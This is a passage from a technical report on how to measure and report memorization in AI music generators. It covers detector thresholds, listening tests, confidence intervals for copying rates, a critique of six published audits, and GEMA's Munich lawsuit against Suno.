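Yuan and colleagues generated 1,200 samples with YuE, each from a 30-second audio prompt and the original lyrics of a training song, which should encourage copying. They used ByteCover2 to compare the samples with 1,200 training examples and examined the highest 1% of the similarity scores. For reference, they used Covers80, which contains known cover versions, and GTZAN, a collection sorted by genre. The YuE scores were well below those for Covers80 and moderate even compared with those for GTZAN. They found occasional short repeated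 motifs, especially percussive loops, but concluded that YuE doesn't copy extensively.

The way they pooled the scores could have hidden a great deal of copying. They appear to have compared every sample with every training example, which gives 1.44 million pairs and puts 14,400 in the top 1%. Only 1,200 pairs pair a sample with its own source. Even if every sample had copied its source, those pairs would have made up a twelfth of the top scores and barely moved the median.

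Kim and colleagues describe the audit's decision criterion as "distributions only" and list no listening test. Without a threshold or any confirmed cases, the audit can't establish a copying rate or show how many copies ByteCover2 would have missed. Listening to each sample's closest match, or at least to the few dozen highest-scoring matches, would have been much more informative. Using a single embedding for a whole song can also make a short copied passage harder to detect. Yuan and colleagues didn't use the newer ByteCover3 because it specializes in shorter segments, but that might have made it better at finding a copied chorus.

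Yet YuE has generated music similar to known songs when given their lyrics, even without a style description. For one Mandarin song in *Bob's Confetti*, an AI judge scored the similarity at 0.88 for melody and 0.85 for rhythm.

### Version models on AI-made copies

A network trained on human covers may not recognise a new version of a song generated by an AI model. Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, tested CLEWS on 20-second excerpts from 70 real plagiarism allegations. They also altered the originals and used three open models to generate new versions from them. They first applied one distance threshold, chosen to favour precision over recall, to every kind of copy, then trained a classifier on the differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings instead of combining those differences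 into a single distance.

| Kind of copy | Found by CLEWS distance | Found by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original with changed pitch or tempo | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Alleged human plagiarism | 30.6% | 86.5% |
| AI-generated version | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| AI-generated version with changed pitch or tempo | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The 15% is probably a pessimistic estimate for CLEWS. The test deliberately included unrelated pairs that CLEWS places close together, which makes the threshold stricter. It also counted every AI-generated version as a copy, although some may have kept little of the original tune.

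The classifier's results also need caution. In an early experiment, a classifier whose only input was whether the excerpts contained usable vocals scored better than the final one, because this revealed how the researchers had made each pair. Koutsikos and colleagues removed that shortcut, but others may remain. They had also mixed human vocals back into the AI-generated versions, so the classifier may partly have recognised the singing. They recommend using the classifier to select cases for expert review.

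In the MixAudio audit, two version models, CLEWS and Kim and colleagues' musicDNA, found far more of the confirmed copies than CLAP or the token tests did. But version models are meant to find copies that repeat a composition in a different timbre, and none of the confirmed copies did, so the audit doesn't show how well the models find such copies.

### Transcription errors, short motifs, rhythm and folk tunes

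Transcription errors can make a real copy look different from its source. If a program transcribes 90% of notes correctly and its errors in the two recordings are independent, a perfect copy would score only about 0.81 by notes and 0.66 by intervals. Synthesizers are especially hard to transcribe. In the MixAudio audit, a filter sweep or resonance could sound like an extra note even to listeners. The program also has to decide which part is the melody, and Lu and colleagues note that some songs have several melodic parts or pass the tune from one instrument to another. Using the published score for the original removes transcription errors from that side of the comparison.

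Short motifs cause the opposite problem, because they match too easily. Suppose that each interval in a melody takes one of five equally likely values, and that the training set has 1,000 songs of 300 notes each. A seven-note tune has six intervals, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible tunes and about 300,000 places where one could start. Any given tune would appear about 19 times by chance. With 12 notes, the expected number falls below 0.01. Real melodies favour some intervals over others, which makes chance matches even more common. A match on all seven notes of the example at the start of this section would therefore be poor evidence of memorization on its own. According to Yin and colleagues, one Music Transformer user wanted a check that the model took no more than 6 or 8 consecutive notes from its training data, but such a rule would also reject many original melodies.

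In techno, hip-hop and other styles led by rhythm, the most recognisable part of a track may have no melody. Ji and colleagues had to exclude one court case because it contained no pitched notes, and Kim and colleagues didn't audit bass or drum parts. A low melody score doesn't rule out a copied drum pattern. A tester can compare the timing of the drum hits, but simple beats have fewer possible variations than melodies, so they are more likely to match by chance. A fingerprint match to the drum recording would be stronger evidence.

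Folk tunes are difficult because musicians have long learned them by ear and changed them, so a training set could contain dozens of related versions of one tune. If a generative model outputs the tune, a version model may correctly match it to all of them, but this doesn't show that the generative model memorized any one recording. The second-nearest test would probably not flag the output, because several versions would be about equally close. To link the output to one recording, the tester needs a detail that the other versions lack, such as an unusual ornament, an added bridge or a particular countermelody. The same applies to two modern songs that borrow from one traditional melody.

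## Setting thresholds, listening and reporting a rate

A detector gives each pair of recordings a score. To turn scores into a copying rate, a tester has to choose a threshold, listen to the pairs that pass it, and divide the number of copies by the number of outputs tested. The MixAudio audit that Kim and colleagues published in October 2026 describes each step in enough detail to follow.

MixAudio generates stems from audio alone. The prompt is one or two seconds of a recording whose sound the new stem should imitate. An optional context, which is a mix of the song's other stems, sets the harmony and tempo. The system logs these inputs so that it can credit their rights holders. The audit looked for outputs that copy a training recording that isn't in the log.

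The audit covered 994 generated stems, or queries, all for melodic instruments such as guitars, keyboards and brass. MixAudio generated 497 of them from exactly the inputs it had received in training, and the other 497 from inputs taken from tracks outside the training set. Four detectors then searched the training set for the closest match to each query. Two were version models (CLEWS and the team's own musicDNA), and two were general embeddings (CLAP and MERT).

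### Choosing a threshold

Copet and colleagues fixed MusicGen's 80% rule in advance, and Bralios and colleagues took their threshold from a model that had plainly memorized its small training set. Neither method shows how often unrelated music would pass. Kim and colleagues measured that directly, using the queries from unseen tracks as a null distribution:

1. For each of the 497 unseen queries, find the most similar training stem and note the score.
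2. Sort the 497 scores and take the 25th highest as the threshold, so that 5% of the unseen queries pass.
3. Apply the same threshold to the 497 training queries, leaving out stems from the track that supplied the query's own inputs.

The thresholds were 0.971 for CLAP and 0.974 for MERT, which measure similarity, and 0.672 for musicDNA and 0.812 for CLEWS, which measure distance. These numbers apply only to this catalogue and this way of computing the scores. Anyone testing another model has to repeat the procedure.

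The first step uses the score of the nearest training stem because a search gives every output many chances to match. If an unrelated pair has a 0.01% chance of passing and a search compares an output with 10,000 unrelated recordings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Agostinelli and colleagues set a threshold for MusicLM that allowed just under 0.01% of mismatched pairs to pass. That was strict enough for their test, which compared each output with one recording, but it could be far too loose for a search.

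A 5% threshold is loose too, but here it is used only to choose what people will listen to. If the model had memorized nothing, each detector would flag about 25 of the 497 training queries. The actual counts were 34 for musicDNA, 35 for CLEWS, 31 for CLAP and 24 for MERT. Even an excess of ten could easily be chance, so without listening, the flags would have been weak evidence of copying.

The controls also included the duplicates described earlier. Without the nine duplicates it flagged, musicDNA would have flagged 16 of 488 controls, or 3.3%. Its threshold was therefore stricter than the nominal 5%, and some copies may have scored just below it. A tester who finds duplicates among the controls should remove them and set the threshold again.

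### Judging the flagged pairs

The four detectors flagged 171 different stems. Some detectors matched the same stem to different training recordings, so the listeners, three of the audit's authors, had 213 matches to judge. For each match, they heard the generated stem, the training stem and the full recording the prompt came from, each alone and in its mix. They could see the instrument family but not which detector had flagged the stem, and each listener heard the matches in a different random order.

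They sorted every match into one of six categories:

| Category | What the listener hears | Copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The output, the training stem and the prompt's source all sound like one recording | Yes, but the prompt may explain it |
| Type I | The output has the composition and timbre of a training stem that was not an input | Yes |
| Type II | The output repeats a composition in another timbre, and the copied part is central to the piece | Yes |
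| Incidental | The output repeats a composition in another timbre, but the copied part is minor | Yes, minor |
| Commonplace | The two share only stock material, such as a familiar chord progression | No |
| Unrelated | The two share no melody or chord progression | No |

As a working rule, the listeners decided whether shared material was commonplace by asking whether reusing it in their own music would raise a plagiarism concern. They allowed a duplicate to differ from the prompt's source in one or two notes, but rejected a match whose final chord was played one note at a time. They found nearly identical lines hard to judge if one note fell off the beat or a chord's notes were arranged differently.

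The final category was the majority choice. All three listeners agreed on 178 of the 213 matches, two agreed on 30, and on the other five all three differed, so they listened again together. Kim and colleagues report the agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the share of listener pairs that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the listeners used each category. When only two of the three listeners agree, one of the three pairs agrees, so P_o = (178 + 30/3) / 213, or about 0.88. The reported kappa of 0.75 implies that P_e is about 0.53. P_e is this high because most matches were unrelated, and even careless listeners would often have agreed on that. On the simpler question of whether a match was a copy at all, all three listeners agreed on 191 matches, and kappa was 0.82.

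Researchers often call a kappa of 0.60 or more substantial. In the listening study by Batlle-Roca and colleagues, agreement was about 0.60 for melody, between 0.32 and 0.47 for voice, and close to chance for the flawed excerpts from Stable Audio Open. The MixAudio listeners probably had an easier task, since most of the copies they heard were near-identical recordings. They were also colleagues who had worked out the categories together, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would apply the categories the same way.

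Batlle-Roca and colleagues used several safeguards that an audit could adopt. They recruited people from outside the team and asked about a "match" instead of a copy or plagiarism, to avoid leading them. One case in ten had an obvious answer, and the study excluded anyone who did badly on those. Each case got at least three judgments, and ties got more. In a memorization audit, the obvious cases should include both real copies and unrelated pairs, because a listener who calls everything a copy would pass a test that contained only copies.

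### One copy and 31 duplicates

The listeners confirmed 32 of the 171 flagged stems as copies, and 31 of these were duplicates, mostly because a producer's stems had reached the catalogue through an intermediary and then again under a direct contract. In every case, the rights holder was already in MixAudio's record.

The remaining case was a Type I copy that all three listeners identified and both version models had flagged. This is the copy that came back in all eight repeat runs with its musical context and in none of the eight without it. Even with so few runs, the 95% intervals for the chance of a copy do not overlap, running from 63% to 100% with the context and from 0% to 37% without it. Kim and colleagues counted a recurrence when musicDNA's distance to the original stayed under the threshold, so these 16 results depend on the detector and not on listeners.

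An audit that used only short prompts would probably have missed this copy. This audit found no Type II or incidental copies, and so no case of MixAudio playing a training melody with a different sound.

### How the detectors compared

Because the listeners had judged every flagged stem, Kim and colleagues could score the detectors against a set of confirmed copies, which earlier audits lacked. They also ran the token tests used for MusicLM and MusicGen on MixAudio's own tokens.

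| Detector | Copies found, of 32 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 29 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| CLEWS | 22 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| CLAP | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MusicLM-style token test | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MusicGen-style token test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MERT did better than CLAP, but only seven of its 24 flags in the training half were copies, and most were unrelated stems. The MusicGen-style test flagged only four stems, all unrelated. Even with musicDNA, whose precision was 0.49, about half the flags were false alarms, so a tester who reported every flag as a copy would have roughly doubled the count.

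The gap between the version models and the other models is far too large to be chance. The ranking of the two version models is less certain, because 32 copies is a small sample. The 95% interval for recall is 75% to 98% for musicDNA and 50% to 84% for CLEWS.

These recall figures also cover only copies that at least one of the four search methods flagged. If all four missed a copy, nobody listened to it, and it isn't among the 32. The pool used for scoring was selected partly with musicDNA and CLEWS, which favours them over the token tests.

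As with TANGO, the overlap between the two version models' results gives a rough estimate of how many copies both missed. One model found 29 copies and the other found 22. At most 32 of these were distinct, so both models found at least 19 of the same copies. If the models missed copies independently, the total would be at most 29 × 22 / 19, or about 34. But musicDNA and CLEWS do the same task and are likely to miss the same copies, so the true total could be higher.

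The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, Kim and colleagues both built musicDNA and did the listening. Hiding the detectors' names makes deliberate favouritism difficult, but the listeners may still have judged copies by the same idea of copying that guided musicDNA's design. Second, the confirmed copies included no melody in a new timbre, the kind of copy that version models are meant to find. The audit also excluded vocals, bass and drums, and Kim and colleagues expect that vocals and lyric prompts would produce the re-performed copies they didn't find.

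### From a count to a rate

The same audit can yield very different rates. Flagged stems made up 17% of the 994 queries, but most of them were not copies. Counting all 32 confirmed copies gives 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 4.5%, though the prompt may explain 31 of them. The one remaining copy can only have come from training, which gives a rate of 0.2% over the 497 training queries. Dividing by all 994 queries would halve that rate by including unseen tracks, which are a separate test.

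A single copy says little about the exact rate. If every query has the same probability p of producing a copy, the exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs between two values. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing one or more copies is 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)^497 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.005%.

At the upper limit, the chance of seeing one or none is 2.5%:

(1 − p)^497 + 497p(1 − p)^496 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 1.1%.

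The rate of 0.2% could therefore be anything from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

The unseen half produced no copies apart from duplicates, but a true rate above zero could easily have given the same result. The largest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no copies is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/497) ≈ 0.6%.

For a quick estimate, 3/n gives almost the same answer. This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval used for the single copy would put the upper limit at about 0.7%, so a report should state which kind it uses.

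Both calculations assume that the queries are independent, but these were not entirely so. The unseen queries came from at most 168 tracks, about three queries per track. If a track tends to produce copies either every time or never, the effective sample is closer to 168 than to 497, and the upper limit rises to about 1.8%. More queries from the same tracks would narrow the calculated interval without adding much information, so it is better to sample more tracks.

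The interval doesn't allow for missed copies either. If the search and the listeners together find a share r of all copies, finding none in n queries is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/(n × r). The share is probably high for copies like the duplicates, but it could be very low for re-performed copies. In the plagiarism test by Koutsikos and colleagues, CLEWS found only 15% of AI-generated versions of songs. At that recall, finding no copies in 497 queries would be compatible with a rate of up to about 4%. The two tests used different thresholds, so 4% is only an illustration, but it shows that a poor detector can matter more than a small sample.

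A rate also needs a baseline. *Ghost in the Encoder* gave the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs to ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator, and used CLEWS to rank the 2,000 original recordings by their similarity to each output. The right original was in the top ten for 5.5% of outputs when the model also wrote its own description of the song from the lyrics, and for 2.2% without the description. Random ranking would give 0.5%.

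The difference of five percentage points is good evidence that outputs resemble the originals more than chance would predict, but it isn't a copying rate. Lyrics suggest a genre and a rhythm, which could raise the original's rank even if the song wasn't in the training data. Songs released after the model was trained would be a fairer baseline than random ranking. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can confirm that the 2,000 songs were in its training set, and the paper reports only informal listening.

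### What "none found" means in six published audits

Few developers measure memorization, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. Kim and colleagues list six music audits. The earliest is in *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020), which describes an OpenAI model that sings given lyrics in the style of a given artist.

| System | Compared with | Detector | Listening | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
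| Jukebox | The song behind the prompt | None | Yes, number of samples not stated | No new version noticeably similar to the original |
| MusicLM | The prompt's own continuation | Semantic tokens | No | Under 0.2% exact, about 1% approximate |
| MusicGen | The prompt's own continuation | Codec tokens | No | Curves, with no rate in the text |
| Stable Audio 2 | The whole training set | CLAP | 50 closest outputs | None found |
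| Stable Audio Open | The whole training set | CLAP | 50 closest outputs per batch | None found beyond simple sounds |
| YuE | 1,200 training examples | ByteCover2 | No | No extensive copying |

For Jukebox, "none found" means that its developers heard no close copy when they gave the model an artist and lyrics from the training data. They noticed occasional echoes in bass lines, drums and melodic intervals. The model had trained on 1.2 million songs, so a tune copied from another song would have gone unnoticed unless a listener knew it. In a second experiment, the developers gave Jukebox the first 12 seconds of existing songs. If those seconds included singing, the continuations tended to imitate the original tune and rhythm. Dhariwal and colleagues write that even the closest continuations moved on to new material after about 30 seconds, but a substantial passage could have been copied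 before then.

Neither Agostinelli and colleagues nor Copet and colleagues reported zero matches, although MusicLM and MusicGen are sometimes grouped with the negative results. An output without a match could still have copied a different track, or the same track with different tokens, and the MixAudio comparison suggests that the second kind of miss is common.

The Stable Audio 2 audit doesn't support a numerical upper limit on the rate of copying, although Evans and colleagues call their study exhaustive. People listened only to CLAP's top 50 of the 6,152 outputs and found no copies. Zero copies in all 6,152 would imply a rate below 0.05%, but that calculation works only if any copy would have ranked in the top 50. A tester can't use 50 as the denominator either, because those outputs were not a random sample.

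The same applies to Stable Audio Open. *Stable Audio Open* notes that the model can't produce intelligible speech or singing and generates at most 47 seconds, so the result has no bearing on copied lyrics or whole songs. A later paper, *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, did find evidence of copying. It grouped 6,000 of the model's training tracks into clusters and picked 60 from the densest regions, where copying seemed most likely. It shows one output in detail, and nearly every moment of that output most resembles the same moment of the training track. This is strong evidence of one copy, but the paper summarizes the rest as an average CLAP similarity of 0.69, with no count of copies and no listening test, so it doesn't give a rate either.

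The YuE audit showed only that similarity scores as a whole were not unusually high, so there could still be many copies among the outputs. Yuan and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the design "maintains creativity without plagiarizing", a broader claim than the audit supports.

None of the six audits reports a confidence interval or estimates how many copies its detector would miss, so readers can't rank their results. For example, the MixAudio rate of 0.2% doesn't show that MixAudio copies more than a model whose developers found no copies.

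### A reporting checklist

- **Copy:** Define what counts, and report recording-level and composition-level copies separately.
- **Prompts:** Give the number of prompts, their source, the number of runs for each, and the number of different tracks behind them.
- **Search:** State whether the test compared outputs with the whole training set or only with the prompt's source, and which instruments or voices it excluded.
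- **Threshold:** Name the detector, its threshold, and the share of unseen controls that pass.
- **Duplicates:** Check both the training set and the controls, and count matches that the prompt could explain on their own.
- **Listening:** State how many pairs people heard, who they were, what they could see, and how often they agreed.
- **Missed copies:** Test the detector on known copies of each kind, including re-performed ones, and report its recall.
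- **Rate:** Give the numerator, the denominator and a 95% interval, even if the count is zero.

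## Testing a commercial music service from outside

Most of the tests described so far require access to the model, its training data, or both. Someone testing a commercial song generator from outside can only enter prompts and collect the recordings it returns. The tester can still guess which songs the developer trained on, write prompts meant to reproduce them, and compare the outputs with the published originals.

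Well-known songs are the best targets. They exist in many recordings, covers and remixes, so a training set probably contains them several times. A published score also gives the tester a reliable version of the melody. The results apply only to famous songs, though, because a model is less likely to have memorized an obscure one.

The tester should choose the songs, the prompts and the number of runs in advance, note the date and model version of every run, and keep every output, including those that resemble no existing song, because the memorization rate can't be calculated without them. Finishing quickly also helps, since the company can change the model or start blocking known lyrics at any time, as Suno says it has.

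### GEMA's test of Suno

A lawsuit produced the best-documented test of this kind. GEMA, the German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued Suno over six songs and versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model. Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026, and its judgment, LG München I (2026), describes the test and both sides' arguments about it. The law firm CMS later noted that the judgment was not yet final. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, Suno disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal.

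GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's title and original lyrics, plus a few words about style. They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each prompt repeatedly, and Suno generated two recordings each time.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Times entered | Recordings generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
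| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |

The 338 prompts would have produced 676 recordings. GEMA submitted six of them, choosing for each song the one that showed the copying most clearly.

### What the prompt counts can show

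LG München I gives only the total number of prompts for each song, which was 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". It doesn't record which prompt produced the copy or how many of the other outputs were also copies, so 176 can't be read as the number of attempts GEMA needed to get one. GEMA told the court that other outputs were copies too, but Suno disputed this and GEMA never submitted them.

GEMA lost one of its claims because of this omission. It had argued that Suno made the songs available to the public at times the users chose, a requirement for a claim under one part of German copyright law. The court rejected this because a user who may need up to 176 prompts can't call up the song at will. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public.

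The count does give a lower limit on the rate. At least one of the 176 prompts produced a copy, and if each prompt has probability p of doing so, that result has a 2.5% chance when

1 − (1 − p)^176 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000.

The upper limit depends on what happened with the other prompts. If GEMA stopped at its first copy, the first 175 prompts all failed. That has a 2.5% chance when

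(1 − p)^175 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 2.1%, or about 1 in 48.

If GEMA had instead decided on 176 prompts in advance and exactly one had succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1 in 32. If many of the other outputs were also copies, as GEMA maintained, the true rate could be far higher than either figure.

If GEMA did stop at its first copy, the best estimate of the copying rate is 1 in 176 prompts, or 0.57%. At that rate, the formula for repeated sampling gives 526 prompts for a 95% chance of a copy. Those prompts would produce 1,052 recordings, which fits within one month of Suno's $30 subscription for 2,000 songs. At the two ends of the interval, a 95% chance would take about 140 prompts or about 21,000. The smaller counts give even less precise estimates. One success in four prompts, as might have happened with "Mambo No. 5", is compatible with a rate from 0.6% to 81%.

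These calculations treat all the prompts for a song as equivalent, but GEMA used both versions of the model, and one may copy a song much more often than the other. The judgment gives only a combined count.

The six songs may not be typical either. GEMA entered 3,779 prompts, of which only 338 concerned the songs in the lawsuit. The court treated the rest as irrelevant, which makes sense in a case about six songs, but they would matter a great deal in measuring how often Suno copies. If the other 3,441 prompts covered many songs that Suno failed to copy, a list of six successes would badly overstate the rate. GEMA did submit outputs that it said copied other songs, but not a full record of its attempts. The case can therefore show that Suno could copy these six songs, but not how common such copying is.

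Even a low rate can matter for a popular service. The court noted that Suno had about 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. If one visitor in a hundred had entered the lyrics of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" once, a rate of 1 in 176 would have produced about 125 copies.

### How the court inferred memorization

Both sides agreed that Suno had trained its models on the six songs and that its service had generated the outputs. LG München I reasoned that if an output was long, complex and very similar to a training song, the similarity could have come from the prompt, chance or memorization. It ruled out the prompt and chance, which left memorization.

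Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the copies with hundreds of targeted prompts over several months. The court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it doesn't steer the output towards the original. Rewording the prompt after each attempt to get closer to the song would have been different, in the court's view. Morrison Foerster expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal (*Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*).

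The court was right about the model, but choosing the closest of 352 outputs also makes an accidental match more likely, and how much this matters depends on the length of the match. If each interval has five equally likely values, the rough assumption from the section on melodies, and every output has 300 notes, a given seven-note hook would turn up by accident about seven times in 352 outputs. A given 20-note phrase would turn up in about one such test in 180 million. The number of attempts is therefore a serious objection when the match is a hook, but hardly matters when it is a whole verse. Suno did not claim that the outputs were accidental.

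Suno also argued that its model's parameters are too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court called this irrelevant, because GEMA hadn't claimed that the model stored everything. The training set held millions of recordings, and six songs are only 0.0006% of one million, so a limit on total storage can't rule out that the model memorized a few songs.

Suno asked why the model would have retained these six. The most likely reason is repetition, which Suno's own account supports. It told the court that a training set may contain several variations of one work, which strengthens the learned link between details such as the title or lyrics and the music's key or rhythm. A prompt with those details then tends to produce music with similar properties. This nearly explains how a model learns to make a composition-level copy.

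The two sides also defined regurgitation differently. Suno argued that it meant an exact copy of training data, which GEMA hadn't shown, and that merely similar outputs showed "memorization effects". The court did not require an exact copy, reasoning that this would be an unrealistic test because audio models are designed to discard detail that people can hardly hear.

It also did not require more than one output per song, because the network first calculates the probabilities, and chance enters only when the system picks a token. A copy that appears once in many attempts can therefore still be evidence of memorization, although it doesn't show how easily other users would get one.

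Suno asked for a court-appointed technical expert, and the court refused. It found no plausible alternative explanation of how the outputs came about, either in Suno's arguments or in the technical report Suno had commissioned. An expert with access to the weights could still have answered questions that the outputs leave open, such as how probable each copied passage was under the model. An expert might also have helped establish whether the model had memorized one recording of a song or learned the tune from many versions. That distinction did not affect GEMA's claim, which covered only the compositions, but it could matter to the owner of a particular recording.

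### Comparing the songs without a court expert

The judges compared the music themselves. Under the case law they applied, the standard is what an average listener hears, and they counted themselves as average listeners. At a hearing on 9 March 2026, they played all six originals and all six outputs aloud. They also read the originals and outputs in musical notation, mostly from a report that GEMA had commissioned. Suno's transcriptions differed from those in the report only in places.

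The legal question was whether the output contained at least one recognisable element of what made the song original. An output can meet that test despite many differences from the song, so the test is looser than the definitions of copying used in most memorization research. The details in LG München I allow a stricter reading, and the evidence is much stronger for some songs than for others.

| Song | Closest match | Main differences |
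|---|---|---|
| "Forever Young" | Verse melody the same except for one neighbouring note | Beat doubled, longer intro, no closing trumpet solo |
| "Big in Japan" | Every note of the verse has a counterpart | Simpler synthesizer riffs, some chords changed |
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Same key and tempo, nearly identical chorus melody | No intro or short ending, some melody notes changed |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Most of the melody and the alternating bass | Some notes a semitone lower, no sample from the 1949 recording |
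| "Daddy Cool" | Question-and-answer vocals with small changes | Simplified bass riff, different string parts |
| "Rasputin" | Same rhythm in both parts of the verse and in the chorus | Chorus in another key, with a partly different melody |

These are composition-level copies. GEMA claimed no rights in the lyrics or the recordings, and the outputs differ from the originals in ways that would make many of the methods described earlier fail. In "Forever Young", for example, the longer intro makes every section start about 15 seconds later than in the original. That shift alone would make a cell-by-cell comparison of the two spectrograms fail, and the beat and production are also new.

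The match in key and tempo for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" is useful extra evidence because the prompt specified neither. It would be weak evidence on its own, since many pop songs share a key and tempo.

Part of the verse of "Rasputin" closely resembles "Kâtibim", a Turkish folk song, so an output with the same verse might have drawn on the folk song instead. GEMA's report therefore set out the notation for the original, the output and the folk song on three lines. The folk song has no such chorus, so an output that combines the verse with a similar chorus suggests that "Rasputin" was the source. However, the output's melody differs most from the original in the chorus. The court noted that the new melody fits beneath the old one as a second voice and that the rhythm is identical.

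Suno had also commissioned a musical expert, who found only limited originality in much of the material, but the court could still cite the report for protectable elements in five of the six songs. In "Forever Young", the expert considered the intro's synthesizer figures and the closing trumpet melody original. Suno then pointed out that the output contained neither the trumpet solo nor anything corresponding to the intro. The court accepted that the solo was missing but found the song's original features in the verse and chorus, which the output did contain. Suno also argued that the songs borrowed from earlier music, which for "Forever Young" included Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World". The judges heard no legally relevant similarity to either work.

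As a listening test, the hearing lacked some basic safeguards. The judges knew which song each output was supposed to resemble, and they had no unrelated outputs for comparison. In the MixAudio audit, by contrast, most of the pairs that listeners heard turned out to be unrelated. Better safeguards might have changed the result for "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", but probably not for "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", because the matching passages in those two are so long.

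### Whether the lyrics explain the melody

Suno's most important objection was that the lyrics themselves had produced the similarity. It argued that the number of syllables, their stresses and the punctuation dictate a song's rhythm and melodic contour, so a model given the full lyrics and the right genre could come close to the original without having memorized it.

LG München I accepted that words affect how a melody can be phrased. A stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, and the number of syllables limits how the notes can be divided. But the court found that lyrics don't fix the pitches, the intervals between them, the chords, the key or the tempo. The same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track. The style descriptions were also too general to determine a tune.

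The court's answer is convincing for long runs of matching pitches, as in "Forever Young", but weaker for rhythm, because the words constrain it. In the chorus of "Rasputin", the court relied on the identical rhythm to make up for differences in the melody, so Suno's objection is strong there. An outside tester should therefore score pitch and rhythm separately and give more weight to pitch when the prompt contains the lyrics.

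The judgment describes no control prompts, although two kinds could have tested Suno's explanation directly.

One test keeps the style description but uses new lyrics with the same syllable counts and stresses as the original. If the melody of "Forever Young" no longer appears, syllables and genre alone don't produce it. If it does appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the new lyrics could have triggered a memorized song by sounding like the original. *Bob's Confetti*, which the court cited, reported that Suno can return a copyrighted song when given nonsense words that imitate the sound of its lyrics. The new lyrics should therefore avoid the original's vowels and rhymes as well as its words.

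An unreleased song is a better control. A songwriter could provide the lyrics, title and style of a finished song that nobody outside the studio has heard. The tester would prompt Suno with these as often as with the famous song's and compare the outputs with the unreleased melody. If good guesses from lyrics explain the copies of the famous melody, some outputs should match the unreleased one too.

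Suppose that a tester chooses six famous songs and six comparable unreleased ones in advance, and gives each the same number of prompts. If the service copies all six famous songs and none of the unreleased ones, lyrics alone become a poor explanation. Should both kinds of song be equally easy to guess, the chance that six copied songs would all be the famous ones is

1 / C(12, 6) = 1/924, or about 0.1%,

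where C(12, 6) is the number of ways to choose six songs from twelve. This calculation would not work for GEMA's six songs if GEMA had picked them because they had already produced copies.

The same uncertainty about lyrics affects evidence in a US lawsuit. In a June 2024 complaint against Suno, major record companies allege that it copied Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". They say that a prompt with lyrics from the song and a description of 1950s rock and roll produced an output with the rhythm and melodic shape of the original chorus. The companies chose this example, so it can't show how often Suno copies songs.

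### Whether the weights contain a copy

LG München I also treated the copies in Suno's outputs as evidence of copies in the model. Under EU law, copyright owners control reproduction "in any form", and German courts count as reproduction any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible, directly or with the help of equipment. The court found that a memorized song meets this definition because the weights are stored on physical servers and a user can hear the song by typing a prompt.

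Suno replied that the model's weights contain only statistical patterns. It argued that no one can point to the part of the model that holds a given song, and that no device can play parameters. It added that a copy should be reliably retrievable, whereas the same prompt to its service gives different results.

The court compared the weights to MP3 files, which discard much of the original sound but still count as copies, and to JPEG files, some of which scatter the information about an image throughout the file. In its view, it is enough that the model can generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the song, and the law doesn't require the same result every time.

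The MP3 comparison is imperfect because every player turns an MP3 file into essentially the same recording, while Suno may have needed many attempts to produce a recognisable song. But much of the variation between Suno's outputs comes from the random choice of tokens, so the court's view fits Cooper and Grimmelmann's account of memorization as a property of the model.

EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court held that this exception covers copies made to prepare the analysis, but not a copy that stays in the finished model and serves no further analysis, so Suno could not use it to defend the copies in its model. It added that Suno could not rely on the exception in any case, because it had bypassed a technical barrier on YouTube to download the songs. The court also applied US law to the copies Suno had made for training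 in the United States, and found that fair use didn't excuse them. It did not decide whether the weights count as copies under US law, because that was not part of GEMA's claim.

In November 2025, the English High Court had found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, do not store copies of its training images. The Munich court instead took recognisable outputs as proof that the weights contained the songs, and it read the EU definition of reproduction broadly enough to cover songs stored in this way.

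A higher German court may soon consider a related question. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, OpenAI has appealed a November 2025 ruling by the same Munich court, which found that OpenAI had stored and reproduced song lyrics without a licence.

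## Testing whether a recording was in the training set

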